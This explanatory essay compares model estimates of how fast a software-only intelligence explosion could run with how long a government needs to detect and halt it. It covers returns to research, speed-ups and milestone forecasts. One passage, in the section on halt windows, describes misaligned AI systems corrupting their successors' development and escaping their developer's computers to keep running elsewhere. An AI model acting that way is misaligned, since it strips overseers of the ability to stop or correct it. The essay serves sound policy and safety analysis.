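# How long a software-only intelligence explosion might last, compared with how fast governments can react

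## What the two durations are

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do AI research and the better software they produce makes them better researchers. This loop would compress years of AI progress into months or less without any increase in computing hardware. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, judge that the productivity gains so far are too small to trigger one.

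Whether a government could interrupt a software-only intelligence explosion depends on two durations. One is how long the acceleration runs before some serious harm can no longer be prevented. The other is how long the government needs to notice the acceleration, decide to stop it and get the work stopped. Writers choose different start and end points for these durations, so the terms must be defined before estimates can be compared.

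### Good's argument, and feedback through software or chips

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its name in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a still better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about AI risk, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), dates Good's first version of the argument to 1959.

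Good's paper, which he did not mean as a warning, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He also called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many later quotations drop this proviso, but Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it.

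The argument doesn't specify how long each round takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the process as a chain in which each AI system creates the next. If each link took twenty years, the chain would still fit Good's description, and governments would have ample time to respond. The speed depends on what the AI systems are improving and how soon the improvement increases their own research ability.

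*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data, fine-tuning and ways of using finished models. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies, so the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which produce more chips.

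The delays differ greatly. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improving a model after its main training takes much less. A new chip design can enter production within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly a year to produce as many chips as already exist, based on the growth of Nvidia's AI chip revenue. New chip factories take years to build. Software improvements can be used in further research almost immediately, on machines that are already running.

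Software research is also likely to be the easiest of the three to hand over to AI. The work is entirely digital, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the training data themselves. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on specialist knowledge passed from master to apprentice in other companies. For governments, this means the loop with the shortest delays would probably start first, inside a few private companies.

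"Software-only" means that software improvements drive the acceleration, though chip production could continue. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, hold hardware constant in their model to isolate the software loop. They call this conservative because new chips would probably keep arriving and add further progress.

### The terms, with small numbers

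Compute means the hardware and processing that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test ideas. Effective compute is the raw compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a developer uses three times as many chips for the same period and finds a training method twice as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold.

A doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, so a quantity that grows by one order of magnitude a year doubles about every 3.6 months.

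A year of progress is the AI progress made in one calendar year at the recent pace, from hardware and software together. Davidson and Houlden put the recent growth of effective compute at roughly tenfold a year, so they count each tenfold increase as one year of progress. They credit half of the progress to hardware and half to software, so each multiplies effective compute by about 3.2 a year (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10). If hardware were frozen and software kept improving at its old pace, a calendar year would bring only half a year of progress. Software would have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one calendar year on its own.

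The unit is rough because it assumes that each further tenfold increase in effective compute will add about as much capability as such increases have in recent years.

Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI systems can do all the work of human AI researchers. Some papers call such systems ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". Full automation covers a wide range of cases, since a company could reach it with a few AI workers per employee or with a million. Davidson and Houlden choose a case in which 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the researcher but thinks 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900.

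Software progress would speed up less than 900-fold, because the new researchers would duplicate some of one another's work and share the same limited compute for their experiments. The initial speed-up is how many times faster software improves immediately after full automation than it did before.

What happens after that jump depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort counts all the work done so far, so 200 people working for one year add as much as 100 people working for two. The value of r reflects diminishing returns both from good ideas becoming harder to find and from researchers working in parallel getting in each other's way.

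Simple arithmetic shows why the value 1 is the dividing line. Davidson and Houlden count software as doubled when the same hardware can run twice as many copies of the AI, or when a gain in ability or speed is worth as much. So after full automation, doubling the software doubles the research workforce, while each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before.

- If r is 1, the workforce has also doubled, so the next doubling takes as long as the last and progress keeps a steady exponential pace.
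- If r is 2, the workforce has quadrupled, so the next doubling takes half as long and progress accelerates.
- If r is one half, the workforce has grown only 1.4-fold, so the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long and progress slows.

A doubling of software in this sense differs from a doubling of effective compute, because one copy of a more capable model may be worth several copies of a weaker one. Estimates in one measure need converting before they can be compared with estimates in the other.

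The elasticity of substitution measures how easily research labour and compute can replace each other. At 0, every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so a tenfold increase in researchers adds nothing if compute stays the same. Between 0 and 1, extra labour helps, but only up to a limit. At exactly 1, the value Davidson and Houlden assume, extra labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. If labour and compute carry equal weight, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the research input.

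Generation time is the calendar time needed for one full round in which an AI system helps produce its improved successor. Ord stresses that it differs from doubling time and gives the relation between them:

doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(improvement per generation)

An AI system that improves fourfold with each six-month generation has a doubling time of three months, as does one that improves twofold with each three-month generation. Their growth curves look similar over a long period, but the system with longer generations improves in fewer, larger jumps. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of systems of intermediate power.

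### Three meanings of "how long would it last"

The question can mean how long it takes for progress to become visibly faster. An acceleration begins before anyone can tell it apart from an ordinary run of good results, and the company's employees would probably see it before outsiders did. The starting point is also partly a matter of choice. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the handover from human-driven to AI-driven progress begins when a 1% increase in AI researchers adds more than a tenth as much to the pace as a 1% increase in human researchers, and ends when it adds more than nine tenths as much. They say both cut-offs are arbitrary.

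The length of the explosion can also mean the time until AI is far beyond human experts, which requires a definition of "far beyond". The scenario *AI 2027* defines it as an AI researcher whose lead over the best human expert is twice that expert's lead over the median expert at a leading AI company. Davidson and Houlden use this definition for comparison. A looser definition shortens the duration without changing how fast AI improves.

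The duration can also mean the time until progress levels off. Software cannot improve forever. Davidson and Houlden point out that no program will give a basic calculator the mental abilities of a top human expert. In their model, r falls with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the limit. Once r drops below 1, progress slows, although it may remain much faster than today's for some time.

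Ord expects something similar, based on the length of the loop. He retells a toy model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. Computer speed first doubles in two years, then in one, then in half a year, and becomes infinite in the model by the end of the fourth year. Real loops would not get that far, because training and testing a successor takes some minimum time. The growth that looked runaway would be the lower part of an S-curve.

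The three answers can be far apart for the same explosion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose full automation makes software improve six times as fast and the pace then stays constant, so that each calendar year brings three years of progress. An observer who receives quarterly figures could see the change after three months. If "far beyond human experts" is six years of progress away, AI reaches that level after two years. If the limit of software is twelve years of progress away, software levels off after four years.

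These durations also apply only if nobody interrupts the explosion. Davidson and Houlden explicitly exclude pauses to understand what is happening, check that it is safe or assess legal risk. Their model is therefore better for estimating how much time a government would have than for predicting what would happen in a country whose government acts.

### How long a halt takes, and how long it may take

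Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, raised the worry about human reaction time before Good's 1965 paper. He argued that people might understand a machine's behavior only long after it had finished its task, and that the slowness of human action could make human control ineffective. He compared this to a driver who reacts to the sight of a wall after the car has hit it.

For a government facing an intelligence explosion, the reaction time has four parts:

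halt latency = detection lag + decision + order + compliance

Detection lag is the time between the start of an acceleration or incident and when a government learns of it. Chan and colleagues expect that much of the relevant evidence will exist only inside the companies, which use their newest systems internally first, so substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. The decision stage lasts until officials have judged the evidence and agreed to act. The order stage lasts until the government issues a binding instruction, such as the June 2026 order against Anthropic. The compliance stage lasts until the work has stopped, which for AI research means the experiments and training runs as well as any product on sale.

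A halt is in time only if

halt latency < halt window

where the halt window runs from the start of the acceleration to the last moment at which a halt would still prevent the harm in question. Suppose detection takes 60 days, the decision 30, the order 10 and compliance 5. The latency is 105 days. At three years of progress per calendar year, AI would advance by about ten months' worth before the work stopped. Whether that is tolerable depends on what those ten months contain.

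Governments can shorten some parts of their reaction time by preparing beforehand. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Ord lists enforced pauses at set capability levels among the possible restrictions. Governments would make most of the decisions about such a pause before the reaction period begins, but someone would still have to establish that a system had reached the set level.

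The halt window may be much shorter than the explosion. Ord warns, as do Chan and colleagues, that misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) could corrupt the development of their successors. They could also escape their developer's computers and keep operating elsewhere. Switching off the original data centre would then come too late, even if software had years of improvement left in it. Each harm has its own window, which need not close when progress levels off. A state that turned a modest lead in military research into a decisive one might keep its advantage after the research stopped, whereas a halt could still spare workers some of the disruption from systems that did not yet exist.

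The halt window could also be longer than the explosion that follows full automation, if a ramp (a period of rising, measurable acceleration) comes first. A one-year ramp would add up to twelve months to the window, but this helps only if somebody recognises the ramp while it is under way. If officials learn of the acceleration only at full automation, the detection lag grows by the same twelve months and the government gains no time to act.

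## How fast research would compound once AI does all of it

Davidson and Houlden simulate software progress from the point of full automation, with hardware held fixed. They model a single feedback loop, in which better software supplies more research labour and the extra labour improves the software. The simulation is only a few lines long, and they spend most of the paper estimating its four uncertain inputs.

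### The growth equations

Let S be the level of software, L the research labour and C the compute available for experiments. Labour and compute combine into a research input R:

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

The exponent α is the weight of labour, which they set at 0.5. This form lets extra labour make up for scarce compute without limit, which is a contested assumption. Software then improves at the rate

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

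where a is a constant that fits the equation to the observed pace of progress.

The exponent λ sets the penalty for doing research in parallel. At λ = 0.6, the value they use, suddenly doubling the research input raises the pace of progress by about 50%.

The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β were zero, a fixed research input would improve software by the same percentage every month. The central estimates imply a β of 0.25. At that value, each doubling of software cuts the percentage gain from a fixed input by 16%.

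Full automation closes the loop, because L becomes proportional to S. A doubling of software then has two opposing effects on the growth rate. The doubled workforce raises it by a factor of 2^(λα), or 1.23, and the scarcer ideas lower it by a factor of 2^β, or 1.19. The net gain is about 3.5%, so each doubling takes roughly 97% as long as the one before. In general:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

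The parameter p is λα, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the workforce doubles at once, and r is λα/β, the returns to research. Progress speeds up only if r is above 1, but how sharply it speeds up depends on both r and p. If r is 2 and p is 1, each doubling of software takes 71% as long as the last, so the doubling time halves over two doublings. With the same r and the central estimate of 0.3 for p, each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, which is a very mild acceleration.

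Without a limit, these equations have software growing to infinity in a finite time whenever r exceeds 1. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume a ceiling, and subtract the same amount from r with each doubling of software so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. They acknowledge that this rule could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if later gains need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

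### Where the four inputs come from

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up is based mostly on researchers' guesses. In a survey, five researchers estimated how much faster all AI progress would go with the assumed 900-fold increase in research labour. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Since software accounts for only half of recent progress, Davidson and Houlden infer a tenfold speed-up of software. When the same researchers estimated the sources of the gain one by one, the result was a 28-fold speed-up.

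Researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario thought that having a tenth of their current compute would slow them by 40%. With some further assumptions, this implies a 21-fold speed-up. The growth equations give a 15-fold speed-up. Having thirty times as many researchers raises the pace 2.8-fold, and having them think thirty times faster raises it a further 5.5-fold. Faster thinking helps more because it avoids the penalty for working in parallel.

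Most of these figures are well above 8. The chosen median is lower because weaker AI systems would have made many of the easy improvements before full automation. This correction is sensible, but its size is a judgement.

The assumed 900-fold increase in research labour looks modest compared with what existing hardware could support. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, treated here as a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily tokens would equal the work of 20 million researchers, though that figure could be perhaps ten times too high or too low. For a company with 2,000 researchers, a 900-fold increase would be equivalent to 1.8 million, slightly below the bottom of that range. The estimate assumes that expert-level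 systems will need no more computing power to run than today's.

The case for r above 1 goes back to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They found that software had probably doubled more often than the number of researchers, so r is probably above 1.

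Davidson and Houlden turn this argument into a number by starting from one well-measured case and adjusting it five times:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision, against growth in researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also buy more capable models | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after their main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to exploit | 1.7 |
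| Easy gains are gone by the time of full automation | 1.2 |

The starting value comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, which found that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. A gain in training efficiency could also produce a better model, and the first adjustment converts that improvement into an equivalent number of extra copies of the existing AI. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that one doubling of training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings of copies, studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, and the adjustment uses 2.

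The later steps are rougher. The drop from 3 to 1.7, for example, comes from comparing two measurements of how fast image-recognition software became more efficient. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI held the level of performance fixed, which excludes some of the gains that researchers made only because they had bigger machines, and found a doubling every 16 months.

The final value of r is close to the starting one only because large corrections cancel. If better models were worth no more than extra copies, the first correction would disappear and r would end near 0.6, where progress fades. Without the correction for larger machines, r would end near 2.1. As a check, counting only the savings in running a model of fixed ability gives an r between 1 and 2. The full range runs from a third of the median to three times the median, which implies a nearly 60% probability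 that r starts above 1.

To estimate the ceiling, they compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 basic calculations in thirty years of learning, and they assume that the first system to automate AI research will take 10^28 to train. On those figures, AI training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They widen this estimate to a range of 100 to a million times.

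They then estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible. A brain sees very little data for its size, and spends only part of its time on anything relevant to AI research. Evolution did not always find the best design, and people have to coordinate through slow speech. They guess a multiplier for the gain from fixing each shortfall, such as 3 to 300 for better data and 3 to 30 for a fundamentally better algorithm. Multiplying the guesses gives a total gain of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They lowered the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap.

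This calculation does little to constrain the answer. It includes no measurement that rules out a 3,000-fold gain from better algorithms. A possible reason to doubt the larger figures, as Davidson and Houlden note, is that Epoch documented no gain much bigger than a hundredfold over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. Davidson and Houlden single out the ceiling as an especially uncertain input.

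The value of p is equally uncertain. They get it by multiplying a λ of 0.6 by an α of 0.5, and say they know of no good evidence for the value of λ.

The model also requires a recent pace of software progress as its starting point, and estimates of that pace vary widely. Forethought collected efficiency doubling times of about 15 months for image recognition, 4 to 6 months for translation and 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, the training compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running models of equal performance had halved about every 3.6 months, although part of that came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a value in between, 6 months. The later model uses 3 months because it measures software progress by the number of AI copies, and one doubling of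 training efficiency is equivalent to about two doublings of copies.

### The results, and the median case by hand

Davidson and Houlden draw the four inputs at random from their ranges many times over, run the simulation for each draw and count the outcomes:

| Total AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | 57% | 41% |
| Ten years or more | 18% | 12% |

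The estimates are meant to be read to one significant figure at most. A variant in which new models need training from scratch gives almost the same results.

AI advanced from GPT-2, which produced mostly rambling text, to ChatGPT in three years, and from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in another three. After full automation, an advance of that size would start from systems that already match human AI researchers.

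For a government, the second column matters more than the first. About seven in ten of the runs that fit three years of progress into one year also fit it into four months (41 out of 57). If an explosion of this size happens, officials who plan for a year would probably have less time than they planned for.

Progress is slower with the median inputs. Software has been doubling every three months, and an eightfold speed-up cuts that to about 11 days. At the old pace, software doubled four times a year and supplied half of all progress, so software alone would need eight doublings to produce a year's worth of total progress and 24 to produce three years' worth. At a constant 11 days each, 24 doublings take about nine months.

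Now let r start at 1.2 and fall towards the ceiling. At eight doublings to the year, a ceiling 11 years away is 88 doublings away. Applying the rule doubling by doubling gives these times:

| Years of progress since full automation | Months at a constant eightfold speed-up | Months with r falling from 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 12 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 15 | 15.1 |
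| 6 | 18 | 26.4 |

The feedback shortens the time needed to make three years of progress by less than two months. Software's doubling time falls from 11 days to between 8 and 9 days after nearly five months, when software is improving almost eleven times as fast as before full automation. By then r has fallen to 1, and the doubling time starts to rise. The first calendar year brings about 4.4 years of progress, and the sixth year of progress takes nearly a year.

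In the median case, nearly all of the speed comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop adds about a third at its peak. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the size of that jump. Three years of progress take 29 months if the initial speed-up is 2, and less than two months if it is 32. The distance to the ceiling matters much less over this stretch. Reducing it from 16 years to 6 lengthens the time from 6.9 months to 9.3.

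Changing r has a much larger effect. If r starts at 0.4 and the other inputs stay at their medians, progress fades so quickly that the first calendar year brings only one year of progress. If r starts at 3.6, the first three years of progress take 2.7 months and the next seven take about four days, with doubling times that shrink from nine hours to under twenty minutes. Nobody could run a meaningful experiment in that time, let alone train a new model. The extreme runs are hard to accept as forecasts. The 12% figure also depends on fast runs, since ten years of progress in four months requires a doubling every day and a half on average.

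### A tenfold pace in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, ask instead how long AI progress would take to reach ten times today's pace. Their values for r come from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers in each field as a proxy for research effort and compared it with efficiency gains. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last excludes values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

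The calculation uses the averages across the three fields, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling of software raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Reaching ten times today's pace requires about 8.5 doublings, rounded up to nine. The first is assumed to take 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. All nine would take 17 months, after which a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

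In the median case above, software reaches ten times its old pace about three months after full automation. Much of the gap comes from the starting speed, because Chan and colleagues assume full automation from the outset but still begin at today's pace. If the first doubling came eight times sooner, the same calculation would give about two months.

Later, the order reverses. The median case peaks just above a tenfold pace and then slows, because r falls as progress approaches the ceiling. The calculation by Chan and his co-authors has no ceiling and no limit from compute or data, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The infinite series of doublings adds up to about 19 months, which means the equation reaches infinite progress about two months after it reaches a tenfold pace. Chan and his co-authors say this cannot happen, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence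 and hardware speed is limited. Their 17-month figure holds only if r stays constant and no other bottleneck appears.

A less obvious difference is the exponent on labour. In Chan and his co-authors' equation, λ plays the same role as p in Davidson and Houlden's, and its value of 1.40 is more than twice the top of the range for p. Taken literally, this means doubling the number of researchers overnight would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas a p of 0.3 gives 1.23 times. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the point, which Chan and his co-authors also make, that additional researchers duplicate each other's efforts. The two values of r are close, at about 1.4 and 1.2. But if r stays at 1.4 and the exponent on labour drops to 0.3, with β lowered to match, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 40 doublings and six years.

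Historical data constrain r, the ratio of the two exponents, better than they constrain either exponent separately, so Davidson and Houlden draw r and p independently in their simulations. The 17-month figure therefore depends heavily on a quantity that the evidence barely constrains, and it deserves less weight than the claim that r may exceed 1.

### How much the evidence on r can bear

These estimates share some authors and data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson worked on three of the papers, and the 1.2 figure comes from a series of adjustments to one estimate for computer vision.

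The supplement by Chan and colleagues lists several ways such estimates could mislead. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period the data cover, and some software gains appear only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, brings large gains when training compute is high and fairly small ones when it is low. Crediting all of these gains to researchers will make the estimate of r too high for a world in which compute stays fixed. The adjustments in the table above correct for this twice, but the 17-month calculation does not correct for it.

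Other omissions bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a number of weaker ones, although a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. Counting published authors can skew the estimates in either direction, depending on whether neighbouring fields that contributed ideas grew faster or slower than the field itself. Economists have tested these growth equations on economies and industries that grow by a few percent a year, but nobody has tested them on a workforce that multiplies within months.

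The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to the summary of their work in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), AI progress has accelerated, but each further unit of progress has required more research spending, and their economic model indicates that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They think this makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

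An intelligence explosion is not ruled out by ideas getting harder to find. Every model discussed here already assumes that they do, since β is above zero in each. Computer chips show how the two can coexist. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from an American think tank, cites a finding by Bloom and other economists that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes 18 times as much research input as it did in 1971. Over forty years, that is about 20 doublings of transistors for a little over four doublings of research input, or an r of nearly 5. The economists counted spending on equipment as well as on people, so a figure for labour alone would be lower.

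Progress accelerates only if the AI workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and on the median inputs it does so by a thin margin. Acceleration requires β to be below 0.3, and the central value is 0.25. If Garicano and Imas are right to the extent that r starts at 0.8, and the other inputs stay at their medians, three years of progress would take about 27 months instead of seven. The first year after full automation would still produce about two years of progress because of the initial jump.

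Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. If the loop is as weak as he thinks, the time governments had to react would depend almost entirely on how large the initial speed-up was and how quickly it faded.

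Davidson and Houlden concede much of the criticism in advance, calling their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and writing that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". Their simulations follow smooth trends, which leaves out both the discovery of a radically better approach to AI and a stall in the present approach soon after full automation. They expect the real range of outcomes to extend further in both directions than their results.

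A shortage of data could also make further gains in effective compute less useful than past ones. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. AI systems can produce their own training data where they can check results quickly, as in coding and much of AI research, but in biology they may have to wait for slow and costly experiments. A year of progress in the model could therefore mean a full year's improvement at AI research but considerably less elsewhere.

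Davidson and Houlden defend a coarser claim, that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not reach thirty times without a major change of approach. The arithmetic supports the threefold figure better than the tenfold one. Three years of progress in one requires a large initial jump and an r that does not collapse. Ten years in one also requires returns that stay favourable until software comes close to its ceiling, and a ceiling more than ten orders of magnitude away. This ceiling has less evidence than any other input to the estimate.

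Better estimates of r would need records that only the AI companies hold. Chan and his co-authors ask for figures on how each company divides its research spending among human staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.

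## Forecasts of the time from one capability milestone to the next

Years of progress are an awkward unit for anyone who wants to know when AI will be able to do some particular thing. Other forecasters therefore describe a series of milestones and estimate the time between one and the next. For each step, they guess how long people would need without help from AI, then divide by the speed-up that AI gives:

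calendar time = human-only time ÷ speed-up

If people alone would need ten years to get from one milestone to the next, and AI makes research 20 times as fast, the step would take six months. But AI improves during the step, so forecasters also need a rule for how the speed-up grows.

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). It accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that the first milestone arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and that training compute stops growing then.

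### The milestones in *AI 2027*

- A superhuman coder does any coding task in AI research as well as the company's best engineer. With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each agent finishes tasks 30 times as fast as that engineer. People still choose most of the experiments.
- A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments. This is a demanding version of full automation, because every copy is as good as the best human.
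- A superintelligent AI researcher has a lead over the company's best researcher that is twice that researcher's lead over the company's median one.
- An artificial superintelligence has a lead of that kind in every cognitive task, measured against a whole profession and not just one company's staff.

The speed-up is how many times faster the company makes software progress than it would if its staff had no AI to help them. At a speed-up of 5, the company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI.

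| Step | Median human-only time | Speed-up, from start to end of step | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a separate 15% chance of no delay | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

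The median forecast for the time from the first milestone to the last is about a year, for work that would take people more than a century. The medians for the three steps, shown in the last column, add up to nine months. The overall median is longer because each step could take far longer than its own median, and one slow step can delay the last milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the total time runs from three months to more than seventy years.

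### From coder to researcher, step by step

Suppose a company has a superhuman coder but may not use it, and its human staff must turn it into a superhuman researcher on the hardware they already have. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four cases:

- The first superhuman coder may already be a superhuman researcher, since people are bad at predicting which skills machines will find hard. This has a 15% chance and takes no time.
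- The missing skills may need only new training tasks, such as managing a team of AI coders or predicting how an experiment will turn out. This has a 25% chance and takes about two years.
- Teaching those skills may need much more compute than the coder did, so researchers must first make training more efficient. This has a 30% chance and takes about five years.
- A scientific problem may stand in the way, such as how to learn from far fewer examples. This also has a 30% chance and takes about five years, because AI research has overcome similar barriers within a decade.

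Leaving out the first case, they summarise the rest as a median of four years with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then estimate how much a superhuman coder would speed up AI research at the start. It might write code a hundred times as fast as the human staff, but researchers also wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They multiply the estimated gains from putting most of the company's chips on its best project (1.5 to 3 times), running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catching bugs and stopping failed runs early (1.2 to 2) and designing more elaborate experiments (1.1 to 1.5), and subtract a little because copies of one system share the same blind spots. The result is 5.8, and they settle on a speed-up of 5.

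For the speed-up at the end of the step, the same procedure gave 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and turned to surveys. One calculation starts with staff who work 30 times as fast, but cuts the gain to 7 because each of them has a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of thought. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies this by 3, making them all as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5, and their lack of diversity roughly halves it, which leaves 26. The other calculation starts from the survey of five researchers that Davidson and Houlden also used, and gives 24. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two agreed so well, and chose 25. But both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, so they are not fully independent.

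If the speed-up rises from 5 to 25 by the same percentage with each equal share of the work, four years of human work takes 4.8 months, an average speed-up of ten. The first year's worth takes 2 months, the second 1.3, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.6. The 15% chance of no delay lowers the median to about four months, so the superhuman researcher would arrive in July 2027. If people alone would need ten years, the same calculation shows the work taking a full year.

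### The later steps

For the second step, Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate from the first, because they have no list of missing skills to work from. They suppose that AI research has absorbed about ten years of effort, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matches the company's median researcher. Five more years of effort would bring it level with the best researcher, increasing the total by half, from 10 years to 15. The gap between the best researcher and a superintelligent one is twice as large as the gap between the median and the best, so total effort must grow by half two more times, from 15 years to 22.5 and then to about 34. The second step therefore takes about 19 years of effort at the 2025 rate.

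This result depends heavily on the first guess. If the stretch from the median to the best researcher took ten years instead of five, effort would have doubled from 10 to 20. Two more doublings would bring it to 80, and the second step would take people 60 years.

The speed-up estimates for these later milestones rest on even less data. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best people instead of its median. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which a factor of about 3.25 came from better research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. A superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the speed-up rises from 25 to 250. They multiply by another 8 for the last milestone.

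Some critics object that any task AI cannot speed up will limit the speed of the whole process. If such a task takes 10% of researchers' time, the process can never go more than ten times as fast, a rule called Amdahl's law. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that a researcher with better research taste needs fewer experiments to learn the same amount, so progress could more than double even if every experiment took as long to set up as before. This is a good answer to the general objection, but how well it supports a speed-up of 250 depends on how far taste can improve beyond that of the best human. They see no sign of a limit near the top of the human range, though differences among people provide little evidence about what is possible beyond that range.

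These assumptions imply returns to research (r) of about 4, more than three times the median of 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's model. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that Davidson and Houlden's doubling of r for better models is too small, because newer methods reach abilities that older ones could not have reached with any amount of compute. They point out that a chess champion who studied for billions of years would still lose to the best chess programs. But they haven't measured how large the correction should be either. With an r of 1.2 and the speed-ups unchanged, their formula for the second step gives about 200 years of human work instead of 19, and about three calendar years instead of four months.

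### Guesses about work nobody has done

The human-only times are the weakest part of the method. No team of people has ever turned a superhuman AI researcher into a superintelligent one, so no record shows whether 19 years is a better guess than 190. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% ranges are 2.3 to 380 years for that step and 2.4 to a million years for the next, although they think the million is probably too high. The output of a simulation that multiplies such guesses depends mostly on the beliefs behind them, so someone who doubts that research will accelerate can enter longer times and get slower progress from the same code.

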